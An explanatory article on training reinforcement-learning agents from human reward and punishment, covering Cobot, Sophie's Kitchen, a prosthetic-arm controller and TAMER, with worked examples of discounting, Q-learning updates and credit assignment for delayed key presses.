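# Learning from human reward and punishment: TAMER, policy shaping, COACH and the turn to trajectory comparisons

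## Training an agent by reward and punishment in real time

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns a task by trying actions and receiving numbers that measure how well it is doing. Normally a programmed rule computes those numbers. From about 2001, researchers also built agents that get them from a person (the trainer), who watches the agent work and sends a positive signal when it does well and a negative one when it does badly. This signal is called scalar evaluative feedback, or feedback for short, and is a single number, often just plus or minus one.

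In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had people train an agent to play Tetris. The trainer watches the game and presses one key to reward a placement or another to punish it. If a piece leaves a hole in the stack, the trainer presses the punishment key. The agent then lowers its estimate of similar placements and uses the new estimates to place the next piece. Because the agent learns as it plays, the trainer can see within a few pieces whether the feedback has changed its behavior.

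Nine people trained Tetris agents this way. Nobody told them how the agent learned or which features of the board it used, and at least a quarter of them could not program. Most had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, because they did not think they could get the agent to play any better. Knox and Stone's *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* describes a live version planned for a 2010 conference, in which audience members would train the agent with a handheld remote.

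### States, actions and values on a six-cell grid

Researchers disagree about what the trainer's signal means, and they describe their disagreement in standard reinforcement learning terms. A very small grid is enough to define these terms.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | M | Goal |

The agent begins at Start and can move up, down, left or right. A move off the edge leaves it where it is. The cell it occupies is its state, the move it makes is its action, and its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state (either a fixed choice or a set of probabilities). Environmental reward is the number that a programmed rule computes after each action. Here the rule gives 1 for the move that enters Goal and 0 for every other move. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020), the simplest grid experiments also subtract 1 for every time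 step, but this example omits that penalty to keep the arithmetic short. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the reward rule and the discount factor (explained next) together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all the reward still to come, with distant reward counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less:

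return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the direct route (right, right) earns 0 on the first move and 1 on the second, so its return is 0.9. The detour along the top (up, right, right, down) earns its reward on the fourth move, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.729. With γ = 1, both routes return 1, and the agent has no reason to prefer the shorter one. With γ = 0, the agent is myopic, meaning it considers only the reward for its next action. Every move from Start earns 0, so a myopic agent learning from this reward has no reason to leave Start.

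The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Q(s, a) equals the expected value of r + γV(s′), where r is the reward for the action and s′ is the next state. V(s) is the average of the Q-values at s, weighted by the policy's probability of choosing each action.

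Suppose the agent always heads right from M, and from the top row always heads right and then down into Goal. Then V(M) = 1, so Q(Start, right) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. V(A) = 0.81, so Q(Start, up) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

The last term is the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). It measures how much better an action is than what the agent's current policy would achieve on average from the same state. It needs more care than the others, because it depends on the agent's habits as well as on the action. Here are three agents that differ only in what they usually do at Start:

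| Usual move at Start | V(Start) | Advantage of up | Advantage of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, into the wall | 0 | +0.729 | +0.9 |
| Up | 0.729 | 0 | +0.171 |
| Right | 0.9 | −0.171 | 0 |

Moving up leads to the same cells and the same reward in all three rows, but it is a big improvement for the agent that has been pushing at the wall and a decline for the agent that has already learned the short route.

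### The interactive shaping problem

Removing the rule that gives a reward of 1 at Goal leaves what Knox and Stone call an MDP\R, an MDP without its reward. They replace the missing rule with a person. In their statement of the problem, an agent chooses an action in each of a sequence of states. A trainer who understands a predefined performance metric watches and occasionally sends positive or negative numbers that correlate with their assessment of the agent's recent behavior. The agent must use only those inputs to find the best policy it can according to the metric.

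The agent never receives the metric that the experimenters use to score it. In the Tetris sessions, the metric was the number of lines cleared. The trainers knew this, but the agent learned only from the trainers. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) instead assume that the trainer has a target policy in mind, and that the agent succeeds if it learns that policy. These two standards give different results when the trainer is wrong about the task. For example, an agent that faithfully learns a poor player's idea of good Tetris has learned the target policy but fails when scored by lines cleared.

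One reason to have a person train an agent is that reward rules are hard to write. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The rule would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rule that only roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. A trainer doesn't have to write a rule, and can also change the goal partway through training.

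The trainer does not need to be able to do the task. Flying a helicopter by remote control takes an expert, and some robots have too many joints for any convenient controller, but many people can tell good flying from bad. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the trainer to a sports coach who can help an athlete without being able to perform as well. They also cite work from 2018 in which agents became better at Atari games than the people who had trained them. Judging is also easier than giving advice, since a trainer may see that something went wrong without being able to say what.

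Human feedback can also reduce the number of attempts an agent needs, which matters for tasks like driving, where failed attempts can mean crashes. Knox and Stone's Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines a game by their third game, whereas a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that the two researchers tried themselves reached about 30 after hundreds of games. Other programs, given hundreds or thousands of games, eventually played far better than any agent their trainers produced, so the advantage was faster learning. Knox and Stone also hoped that feedback would let agents learn tasks too complex for them to learn alone, but they did not test that.

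The first practical difficulty is the trainer's reaction time. People respond roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, according to MacGlashan and colleagues. This delay hardly matters in Tetris, where the agent acted less than once a second. In Knox and Stone's other task, a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so a key press arrived one to five actions late. The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so the delay spans roughly 6 to 24 decisions. Working out which earlier actions a late signal refers to is the problem of credit assignment, and designers usually handle it by spreading the signal over recent actions.

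Sometimes the signal is about what the agent may do next rather than anything it has done. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, describe an owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake. The owner wants to stop the dog from eating the cupcake and doesn't mind the staring.

Feedback is also scarce. Trainers get tired, look away or leave, and silence might mean that the trainer approves, is indifferent or has gone. Christiano and colleagues point out that large systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes it impractical for a person to supply every reward.

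The numbers that represent human feedback also have no fixed scale, so it is unclear how much one press of the good key is worth when the environment gives a reward of 1 for a finished task. Knox and colleagues saw two ways to settle this: tune the conversion rate for every task (and probably every trainer), or require trainers to understand the environmental reward, which would exclude the untrained users the method was meant for.

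Trajectory comparisons avoid several of these problems. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and answers that one is better, that the two are equally good, or that they cannot compare them. People took three to five seconds over an average pair. Since they judge a recording and don't give a numerical score, there is no need to correct for reaction time or choose a scale. The software then looks for a reward function that makes the person's choices probable. However, the person no longer indicates which moment in the clip was good.

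### Where the word "shaping" comes from

Knox and Stone took the term "shaping" from animal training. In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), the psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote that reward lets a person shape an animal's behaviour much as a sculptor shapes clay. According to Gail Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), Skinner's article was the first to use the term in print and the first to describe using a clicker to train animals. In 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, Skinner and two graduate students had taught a pigeon to bowl by swatting a small wooden ball down a miniature alley with its beak. They delivered the rewards by hand, whereas an apparatus had delivered them in Skinner's earlier experiments.

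Skinner's instructions for teaching a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose show how the method works. The trainer first pairs a click with food until the click alone works as a reward. The click is needed because a reward delayed by even one second loses much of its effect, and nobody can hand over food that fast. The trainer then clicks for any movement. Once the dog is moving about, the trainer clicks only when it turns towards the cupboard, then only when it moves closer, and finally only when it brings its nose near the handle. Skinner thought a beginner could manage this in five minutes.

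Early in the session, the dog earns a click for facing the cupboard, but a minute or two later it earns nothing for this because the trainer has raised the standard. In 2009, Knox and colleagues conjectured that people would treat software the same way, rewarding improvement more than absolute quality, but they had not tested this.

Two cautions about the analogy. In reinforcement learning, "shaping" more often means adding extra reward to the environmental reward to speed up learning, whereas Knox and Stone use the older sense and keep the two signals apart. The other is that a hungry dog already has a use for food, and a click that predicts food makes it more likely to repeat what it just did. A key press does nothing to a program until somebody writes the rule for what it does, and different designers wrote different rules:

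- 2001: Isbell and colleagues let the inhabitants of an online virtual world, LambdaMOO, reward and punish a software agent called Cobot, which treated their signals as ordinary reward.
- 2002: Two groups carried clicker training over to dogs, one simulated and one robotic.
- 2006: Thomaz and Breazeal had people train an agent in a virtual kitchen. It maximised the sum of human and environmental reward.
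- 2008–2009: Knox and Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which learns to predict the trainer's feedback and takes the action with the best prediction.
- 2011–2012: Pilarski and colleagues fed human signals of plus and minus 0.5 into a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Others, among them Akrour and Wilson with their colleagues, worked on learning from comparisons of trajectories.
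- 2013: Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, presented Advise, an algorithm that treats feedback as a direct label on the agent's choice of action.
- 2017: MacGlashan and colleagues published COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. The same year Christiano and colleagues used trajectory comparisons to train deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots.

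These designers disagreed about what a trainer's key press means. Suppose an agent in the six-cell grid has been pushing at the left wall, then moves up, and the trainer presses the good key. If the press is a reward, the agent should look for the behaviour that brings the most presses over time. If it is a rating of the move just made, the agent need only prefer highly rated moves. The press could also be evidence, from a person who sometimes makes mistakes, that up is the right move from Start, or it might mean only that up is better than pushing at the wall.

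Suppose the agent later learns the short route, moves up again, and the trainer now presses the bad key. On the last reading, this feedback is consistent with the earlier feedback, because the advantage of moving up has gone from positive to negative. On the others, either the trainer has made a mistake or the standard has changed, and the agent has to unlearn something. Zhang and colleagues report that when MacGlashan and colleagues gave several of these algorithms artificial feedback, whether an algorithm settled on a good policy depended critically on whether the feedback fit its designers' assumptions about what feedback means. Designers therefore need to know what a trainer means by "good" before they can build a reliable agent of this kind.

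## First view: feedback is a reward to be maximised

The simplest way to use a trainer's signal is to put it in place of the environmental reward and run a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The designer then needs no new theory of teaching and can use existing methods for rewards that come rarely, tasks with too many states to list, and actions on a continuous scale, such as how fast to turn a motor. Some of these methods come with proofs. Q-learning, used in the worked example below, converges on the correct action values in a task small enough for a table, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, its learning rate falls gradually, and the rule behind the rewards stays the same.

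The better argument for this view is that the trainer can reward an outcome and let the agent find the route. Suppose the trainer on the six-cell grid presses the good key only when the agent enters Goal. With γ = 0.75, the agent learns that moving right is worth 1 from M and 0.75 from Start, and that moving up from Start is worth 0.75³, or about 0.42. The trainer never had to judge a move from Start. If somebody then blocks M, moving right from Start loses its value, and the detour along the top, still worth 0.42, becomes the best choice. A trainer who had approved each step of the short route would have to teach the detour from scratch.

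Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, add that an agent trained this way might find a better route than any the trainer knows. Their example of a simple reward is 0 for the move that reaches the goal and −1 for every other move. They argue that the advantages grow if the agent has a model of how its actions change the state, because it can then plan a route without walking it first.

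### One update with numbers

Sophie's Kitchen is a video game in which a person trains a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Thomaz and Breazeal, in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, describe the first version, which ran ordinary Q-learning. The trainer drags the mouse up or down to send a number between −1 and 1. The game also has rewards of its own: −0.04 in every state short of the goal, and −1 for disasters such as putting the eggs in the oven. After each action, the agent adjusts one number:

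Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + h + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the environmental reward and h is the trainer's numerical feedback. If the agent is meant to learn from the trainer alone, the designer leaves out r. The term with "max" is the highest action value in the next state, s′. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on what just happened, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent closes. Thomaz and Breazeal used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75.

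Suppose Sophie picks up the flour, an action with a current value of 0.2. The trainer gives a reward of 0.5, and the best action in the next state has a value of 0.4.

- New estimate: −0.04 + 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.76
- Gap: 0.76 − 0.2 = 0.56
- Updated value: 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.368

Without the environmental reward, the updated value would be 0.38, so most of the change here comes from the trainer.

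On the next attempt, Sophie turns to face the shelf where the flour is, and the trainer sends nothing. If picking up the flour is now the best thing to do at the shelf, the new estimate for turning is −0.04 + 0.75 × 0.368 = 0.236, and the value of turning rises from 0 to about 0.07. The trainer has never rewarded the turn, but it gains value because it leads to something the trainer did reward. Over many attempts, value spreads backwards from the finished cake to the first ingredient.

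According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* page, 17 of 18 participants taught Sophie the task. The game's own penalties also steered the agent towards the goal, so this result can't show how well human reward alone would have worked.

### Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-based mansion where users chat and type verbs to act on one another. Cobot logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually among five to twenty people. It arrived in September 1999 and at first responded only to people who addressed it. Its designers then wanted it to start conversations. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues argue in *Cobot* that rules for when to do so would have been inaccurate and soon out of date. In May 2000 they let the users train it instead.

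Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, which Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) list in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*:

- Say nothing.
- Start a topic, in one of four ways: propose sports, propose politics, or quote a sentence from the sports or political pages of the *Boston Globe*.
- Start a "roll call", a local word game in which one user announces, say, that they are tired of Monica Lewinsky and everyone who agrees joins in. Cobot had two versions, one that took a noun from the recent conversation and one that took a verb phrase.
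- Comment on the mood of the room ("It sure is quiet").
- Introduce two users whom it had never seen interact.

Anyone could type "reward" or "punish" at Cobot. Cobot also counted verbs that users already aimed at one another, such as "hug" and "spank", as weaker versions of the same signals. All feedback went to whichever of the nine actions Cobot had taken most recently, and the algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. This caused some errors, because Cobot also answered questions between these actions. A user might reward an answer they liked, and the credit would go to an unrelated roll call a minute earlier.

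Cobot's designers gave each user a separate policy because people wanted different things and because Cobot got fewer than 700 training examples a month, too few to learn how the presence of each of about 250 people should change its behaviour. They also expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training and didn't want them to decide what everybody else had to listen to. Each policy was a set of weights that made an action more or less likely in given circumstances, such as a busy room or a recent roll call. When several users were present, Cobot chose its actions from a mixture of their policies.

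Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and users gave feedback on 3,171 of them, or about one in twenty. Of the 254 people who gave any feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer. The learned policy stayed close to choosing at random for most users, but not for a few. The most active trainer, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave feedback on 594 actions, and her policy chose roll calls 99% of the time. User S gave feedback on 69 and preferred comments on the room, which his or her policy chose 38% of the time, against 11% for a random choice. When either of them came into the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards what that person liked.

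A few users' preferences depended on the situation. User O disliked roll calls mainly when there had just been several or when Cobot kept repeating the same one. User P followed Cobot to its home, where it was usually alone, and trained it there with different preferences than in the Living Room.

Cobot shows that an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn people's preferences from sparse, messy feedback in a public place. It is weaker evidence that an agent should maximise the sum of that feedback over time. Isbell and colleagues compared the policies learned for Users M and S with the average reward each user had given to each action, and the rankings agreed almost perfectly. A program that stored only those averages would have passed the same test. User M, for example, wanted roll calls, which Cobot could start without planning any earlier steps.

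### The prosthetic arm

A myoelectric prosthesis is an artificial limb that reads electrical signals from its wearer's muscles and turns them into movement. Setting one up takes an expert, and patients often have to go back to have it recalibrated. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues tried to let users set up and adjust the limb themselves by approving or disapproving of how the arm moved.

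The researchers tested the idea on a simulated arm. An able-bodied volunteer wore electrodes on the left arm and, on a signal every ten seconds, reached out, relaxed or pulled the arm back. The researchers recorded about five minutes of muscle signals for training and another five on a different day for testing. During training, the program played back the recorded signals while a person watched the simulated arm on a screen with the correct position drawn over it. The person pressed one key to give a reward of +0.5 and another to give −0.5. If they pressed nothing, the reward was 0.

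The learning algorithm was an actor-critic, which has two parts. The actor chooses how fast to turn the elbow and the wrist, drawing each speed at random from a bell curve. The critic estimates the value of the current state, V(s). Every 5 milliseconds, the program computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

which is positive when things have gone better than the critic predicted and negative when they have gone worse. If δ is positive, the actor moves the centre of its bell curve towards the speed it just tried, and if δ is negative, it moves the centre away. The width of the curve changes as well. As the critic's predictions improve, the curve narrows and the arm jitters less.

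After a person had trained it for less than ten minutes, the arm followed the target positions for most of the evaluation, both on the recording used in training and on the new one. With a programmed reward (+1 when both joints were close to their targets, −0.5 otherwise), it also stayed on target most of the time, after two and a half times as many updates. Pilarski and colleagues attributed the human-trained arm's small, consistent errors above or below the target mainly to the trainer, who judged the position by eye. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) later extended the approach to a robot in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*.

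The experiment used a simulated arm and muscle signals from one person. The task also required little foresight. The correct position was always on the screen, so the trainer could judge the arm as it moved and never had to reward a distant outcome and wait for the agent to work out how to reach it.

### How far ahead these agents looked

Knox and Stone were the first to point out that designers of these systems nearly always set γ at or below 0.9 when a person supplied the reward, although they rarely go below 0.9 when a programmed rule supplies it. Cobot's value was 0.7, which Knox and Stone learned only by writing to Isbell. Thomaz and Breazeal used 0.75, as did Suay and Chernova for a robot in 2011. Two other systems, one by Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues and one by León and colleagues, used 0.9.

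| γ | System | Weight on a reward ten steps ahead | Steps until the weight halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Cobot | 0.03 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | Sophie's Kitchen; Suay and Chernova's robot | 0.06 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | Tenorio-Gonzalez's and León's systems | 0.35 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | Prosthetic arm | 0.90 | 69 |

The prosthetic arm experiment also discounted future reward steeply, despite its discount factor of 0.99, because each step lasted only 5 milliseconds. A reward one second away was 200 steps away, so it counted for roughly an eighth of an immediate one (0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.134). The volunteer made the next movement ten seconds later, and a reward that far away had a weight of about two billionths.

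Cobot looked much further ahead in clock time, because each of its steps lasted minutes, but it is fairer to compare how much human feedback each agent could take into account. For the arm, the weight on future reward halved after about a third of a second, which is time for perhaps one key press. For Cobot, it halved after two actions, and most of Cobot's actions got no feedback. Both agents therefore learned mainly from the next signal.

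This weakens the best argument for the view. In principle, even a small γ lets an agent trace a route back from the goal, because any value above zero is enough to guide it. With γ = 0.75, a reward of 1 that is 20 moves away is worth about 0.003 now, which is enough if the trainer rewards only the goal. If the trainer also rewards something nearby, that reward easily outweighs the goal. A trainer whose agent looks only a few steps ahead therefore has to approve individual steps, which Knox and Stone call micromanaging, and gets little benefit from an algorithm built to handle delayed outcomes. Raising γ makes the agent look further ahead, but can also lead it to collect approval in a loop and never finish the task.

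### What the view assumes about trainers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal pointed out that the earlier systems all relied on the assumption that a person's rewards are compatible with the kind of reward the algorithms were built for. This assumption holds only if the trainer meets several requirements.

Q-learning assumes that the trainer keeps to the same standard. It builds its estimates from old signals as well as new ones, so if the trainer becomes stricter, the agent acts for a while on approval the trainer would no longer give. If the trainer used to reward an action and now sends nothing, then with α = 0.3 and future reward ignored, the action still has about a sixth of its old value after five more tries. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, concluded that LambdaMOO clearly violated this assumption,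 because users got bored with things they had once enjoyed.

Silence is a related difficulty. The arm's program treated it as a reward of 0, which is lower than expected if the critic has learned to predict approval. But people also go quiet when they are satisfied, as Cobot's users did. When a reward was lower than predicted, the arm widened its bell curve and experimented again. Pilarski and colleagues saw some benefit in this, because it would let the arm adapt when the wearer's needs changed. They also warned that a long spell of inconsistent feedback could spoil a controller that was working well. Freezing the controller after training would prevent this but also stop the arm from adapting.

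The feedback also has to be about the past, because the update applies the trainer's reward to the action just taken. But some of Sophie's trainers used rewards to point out the object they wanted her to pick up.

Finally, the size of the number has to mean something, because the algorithm adds numbers and compares the totals. In Sophie's Kitchen, a reward of 0.5 cancels the game's penalty for twelve and a half steps, and a trainer who sends a full +1 as the eggs go into the oven cancels the penalty for a disaster. Cobot's users could also repeat a verb to make their feedback count for more. User S's feedback averaged about 1.5 points per action judged, and User M's about 1.0. User S may have felt more strongly, or may just have repeated verbs more often.

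## Second view: feedback rates the last action (TAMER)

In checkers, a programmed reward usually stays at 0 until the game ends, so a reinforcement-learning agent has to work out which of its moves lost the game. A person who knows checkers can object to a bad move as soon as the agent makes it, even if the move loses no pieces immediately. Knox and colleagues use this example to argue that an attentive trainer has already weighed an action's long-term effects before giving feedback. If they are right, the agent doesn't need to add up future feedback, because each signal is a complete judgment of what it has just done.

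Learning from feedback then becomes regression, a kind of supervised learning in which a program sees examples with numbers attached and learns to predict the number for new examples. In TAMER, each example is a state and an action, and the number is the trainer's feedback. Knox and Stone write H(s, a) for the feedback the trainer would give to action a in state s, and Ĥ(s, a) for the agent's estimate of it. A TAMER agent fits Ĥ to the feedback it receives and takes the action with the highest estimate. The agent is myopic (γ = 0), meaning it ignores future feedback and relies on the trainer to consider each action's later consequences.

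On the six-cell grid, a TAMER agent learns the short route if the trainer presses the good key when it moves right from Start and again when it moves right from M. If the trainer presses the key only when the agent enters Goal, the agent learns what to do at M but nothing about Start, so it may keep pushing at the wall. Q-learning could find the whole route from the same feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) reports more generally that TAMER learns a bad policy from a trainer who sends plain immediate reward.

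Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, acknowledge that the trainer of a myopic agent has to communicate the right behaviour in every situation. They also think people are inclined to judge behaviour, in which case trainers would make the judgements TAMER uses without being prompted. Knox and Stone (2014) later built VI-TAMER, which uses the learned feedback to plan ahead.

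*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER as "reward replacement" because the agent maximises predicted human feedback instead of a task reward. In 2009, Knox and colleagues had argued against describing human feedback as reward. The reward in a Markov decision process depends on the current state and action under a fixed rule, whereas a key press may refer to something several steps back, and the trainer's standards can change. They also thought that an algorithm that summed future feedback would do unnecessary computation, because the feedback already indicates the best action.

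### How one key press changes the agent

At every time step, the agent goes through the same loop:

1. It adds up the feedback since the last step and calls the total h.
2. If h is not 0, it compares h with the feedback it had predicted for its last action and adjusts its model to shrink the difference.
3. It looks at the new state, predicts the feedback for each available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

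The designer can choose the regression method, as long as it can learn from one example at a time and keep up when the trainer's standards change. For Tetris, Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, used a linear model, which multiplies each feature of the situation by a weight and adds up the results. They described the board with 22 features, including the height of each column and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). The agent works out the board that each legal placement would leave and rates the placement by how it changes the features. After a key press, it adjusts every weight:

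wᵢ ← wᵢ + α × (h − Ĥ) × fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the change in feature i, and α is the learning rate. In an example with two features, both weights start at 0 and α = 0.1. The agent places a piece that adds one hole and raises the tallest column by one row, and the trainer presses the bad key. The agent had predicted 0 and got −1, so both weights fall to −0.1. It now predicts −0.2 for any placement that makes both changes, −0.1 for one that only raises the column by a row, and 0 for one that does neither, so a single key press has changed its preferences even on boards it has never seen.

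The trainer may have objected only to the hole. Suppose the next placement raises the column without leaving a hole, and the trainer presses the good key. The agent predicted −0.1 and got 1, an error of 1.1, so the weight on height rises from −0.1 to 0.01, while the weight on holes stays at −0.1. The agent no longer penalizes height but still avoids holes, though with 22 features it needs more presses to learn which ones the trainer cares about.

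Knox and Stone recommend a learning rate of 0.01 or less. With steps that small and only a few hundred key presses, Ĥ may never come close to the trainer's numbers. That is acceptable because the agent only has to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would. On the six-cell grid, a TAMER agent could estimate 0.02 for moving right from Start and 0.01 for moving up, and still take the short route.

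The model does need to rate actions, however. When Knox and colleagues tried to predict feedback from the state alone, the agent learned little or nothing. They found this unsurprising, because the trainer's feedback would have had to rank all the states correctly against one another. Ranking the few actions available in each state is much easier.

A programmer can turn an ordinary reinforcement-learning program into TAMER with a few changes. Knox and Stone published instructions for converting Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns action values from environmental reward. The programmer sets γ to 0, replaces the reward with human feedback, makes the agent always take its highest-rated action, switches off updates when there is no feedback, and removes the mechanism that passes credit back to earlier actions. The programmer may also lower the learning rate.

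#### Silence and exploration

The agent skips the update when h is 0, since the trainer may have looked away or may have stopped giving feedback because the agent was doing well. Treating silence as a rating of 0 would slowly undo the training. Suppose the agent predicts 1 for its favourite action in some state and 0.5 for its second choice. If each silent repeat moved the favourite's prediction 1% of the way towards 0, it would drop below 0.5 after 69 repeats, and the agent would switch to the worse action even though the trainer had given no negative feedback.

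Most reinforcement-learning agents sometimes act at random, since otherwise they might settle on a poor action and never try a better one. Knox and Stone found that their agents didn't need random actions. If the agent does something the trainer dislikes, the trainer punishes it until the agent predicts worse feedback for that action than for another, and it then tries the other action. This fails if the trainer doesn't know about the best action or can't evaluate it, and Knox and Stone say that such tasks need another method of exploration.

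Reward can also keep an agent from trying better moves. After a few rewards for a mediocre move, the agent will repeat it, because it still predicts a reward of about 0 for every untried move. For this case, Knox and Stone advised their Tetris trainers that they could punish more and reward less until the agent did what they wanted, then reward it heavily. Because these trainers had some coaching, the Tetris results are weaker evidence of what uncoached trainers can achieve.

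### Deciding which action a late key press refers to

Tetris trainers rated each placement while the next piece was falling. The agent could therefore repeat a bad placement once before the punishment took effect, but there was little doubt about which placement the trainer meant. In Mountain Car, which simulates a car on a hill, each action lasts 150 milliseconds, too short for anyone to rate it before the next one begins.

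Knox and Stone assume that each key press refers to a single action and treat the trainer's delay as random. Let f(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds. If an action began b seconds before the key press and ended a seconds before it, the probability that the trainer meant that action is

credit = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

For Mountain Car they assumed that every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was equally likely and that no other delay was possible. The density over that range is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, so the credit for an action is 2.5 times the number of seconds it shares with the range. If the press arrives just as an action ends, the four most recent actions get these shares:

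| Action | Seconds before the press | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second newest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third newest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.375 |
| Fourth newest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The credits add up to 1. The agent uses them to take a weighted average of the recent actions' features, predicts the feedback for that average, and corrects its weights as before. Suppose the car has pushed left for two steps and then right for two when the trainer presses the good key. Pushing left gets 0.75 of the credit and pushing right gets 0.25, even though pushing right is more recent.

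If the trainer was actually praising the switch to the right, most of the credit has gone to the wrong action. Knox and Stone expected such mistakes to do little harm because the credit still goes to nearby actions.

They based their delay model on a 1984 study by the psychologist William Hockley, who timed people as they searched a display and pressed a button to answer. No answers came in the first fifth of a second or so, most came soon afterwards, and a few took much longer. A gamma distribution, which rises quickly and has a long tail, fits this pattern better than the flat range in the table. Knox and colleagues suggested testing each trainer's reaction times and adjusting the curve to match. Neither curve can assign credit to an action that hasn't happened yet, so the Mountain Car instructions told trainers not to press for something they expected to happen.

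### Tetris and Mountain Car

Five of the nine Tetris trainers had a background in AI, and the other four had none in computer science. Each practised for two runs before the one that counted, and the best trainer won a choice of vodka or dinner. Knox and Stone compared the results with figures that other researchers had published for agents that learned from the game's own score:

| Agent | Lines per game by game 3 | Best average | Games to reach it |
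|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| RRL-KBR, which learns action values | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| CE+RL | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The genetic algorithm and CE+RL are policy search methods, which try many complete policies and keep the ones that score best. They play hundreds of games before learning anything, which is why they score about 0 at game 3. A fairer comparison is with an early version of RRL-KBR that cleared about 42 lines by its third game. Its designers rejected it because it had lost what it had learned by the fifth game and eventually played worse than chance. TAMER cleared about 24 more lines than this agent at game 3, which is still a substantial lead but much smaller than its lead in the table.

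Knox and Stone say their agent did not unlearn. Their evidence comes mainly from training that one of them did, because most of the nine trainers stopped giving feedback so early. Total feedback per game rose until the third game and then fell sharply, even though the games stayed about the same length.

It is harder to explain why the agents stopped at 66 lines. Some programs that cleared hundreds of thousands of lines used similar features and the same kind of linear model, so the model can represent far better play. Knox and Stone suspected the small, constant-size updates, which had also frustrated attempts to teach Tetris to Q-learning and Sarsa agents. They also thought a linear model might be able to represent a good policy but not the trainer's ratings. The trainers' understanding of the game may also have limited the agents, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

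In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone compared TAMER with two Sarsa(λ) agents that they ran themselves and that used the same kind of model as TAMER. Nineteen people each trained three TAMER agents for twenty episodes per agent, with the first agent as practice. The score was −1 for every time step until the car reached the top. Knox and Stone tuned one Sarsa(λ) agent for the best total score after 3 episodes and the other for the best total after 20, adjusting one setting at a time through at least fifty rounds of tests.

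On average, the human-trained agents did better than the 3-episode Sarsa agent throughout. They also beat the 20-episode agent for the first five episodes, then performed about as well as it did. Their total score over all twenty episodes was better than either Sarsa agent's. The five best trainers' agents consistently beat both Sarsa agents, and the five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the 20-episode agent. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better.

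This is a stricter test than Tetris. The tuning favoured Sarsa because the trial runs didn't count towards its twenty episodes, but the trainers' preparation didn't count towards TAMER's total either. Trainers with an AI background were told to drive the car themselves until they knew what a near-optimal run looked like. In both tasks, feedback from a prepared person gave the agent a fast start but didn't produce better final performance than the best programs learning alone. Knox and Stone proposed using human feedback early and environmental reward for fine-tuning.

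*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reported the same pattern with TAMER in Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros. Li trained ten TAMER agents, which averaged 120 points after 12 episodes. Published Sarsa agents had needed about 500 episodes to reach that level. Sarsa with a more elaborate design had needed about 50, and reached a nearly optimal 149 points after 300 episodes.

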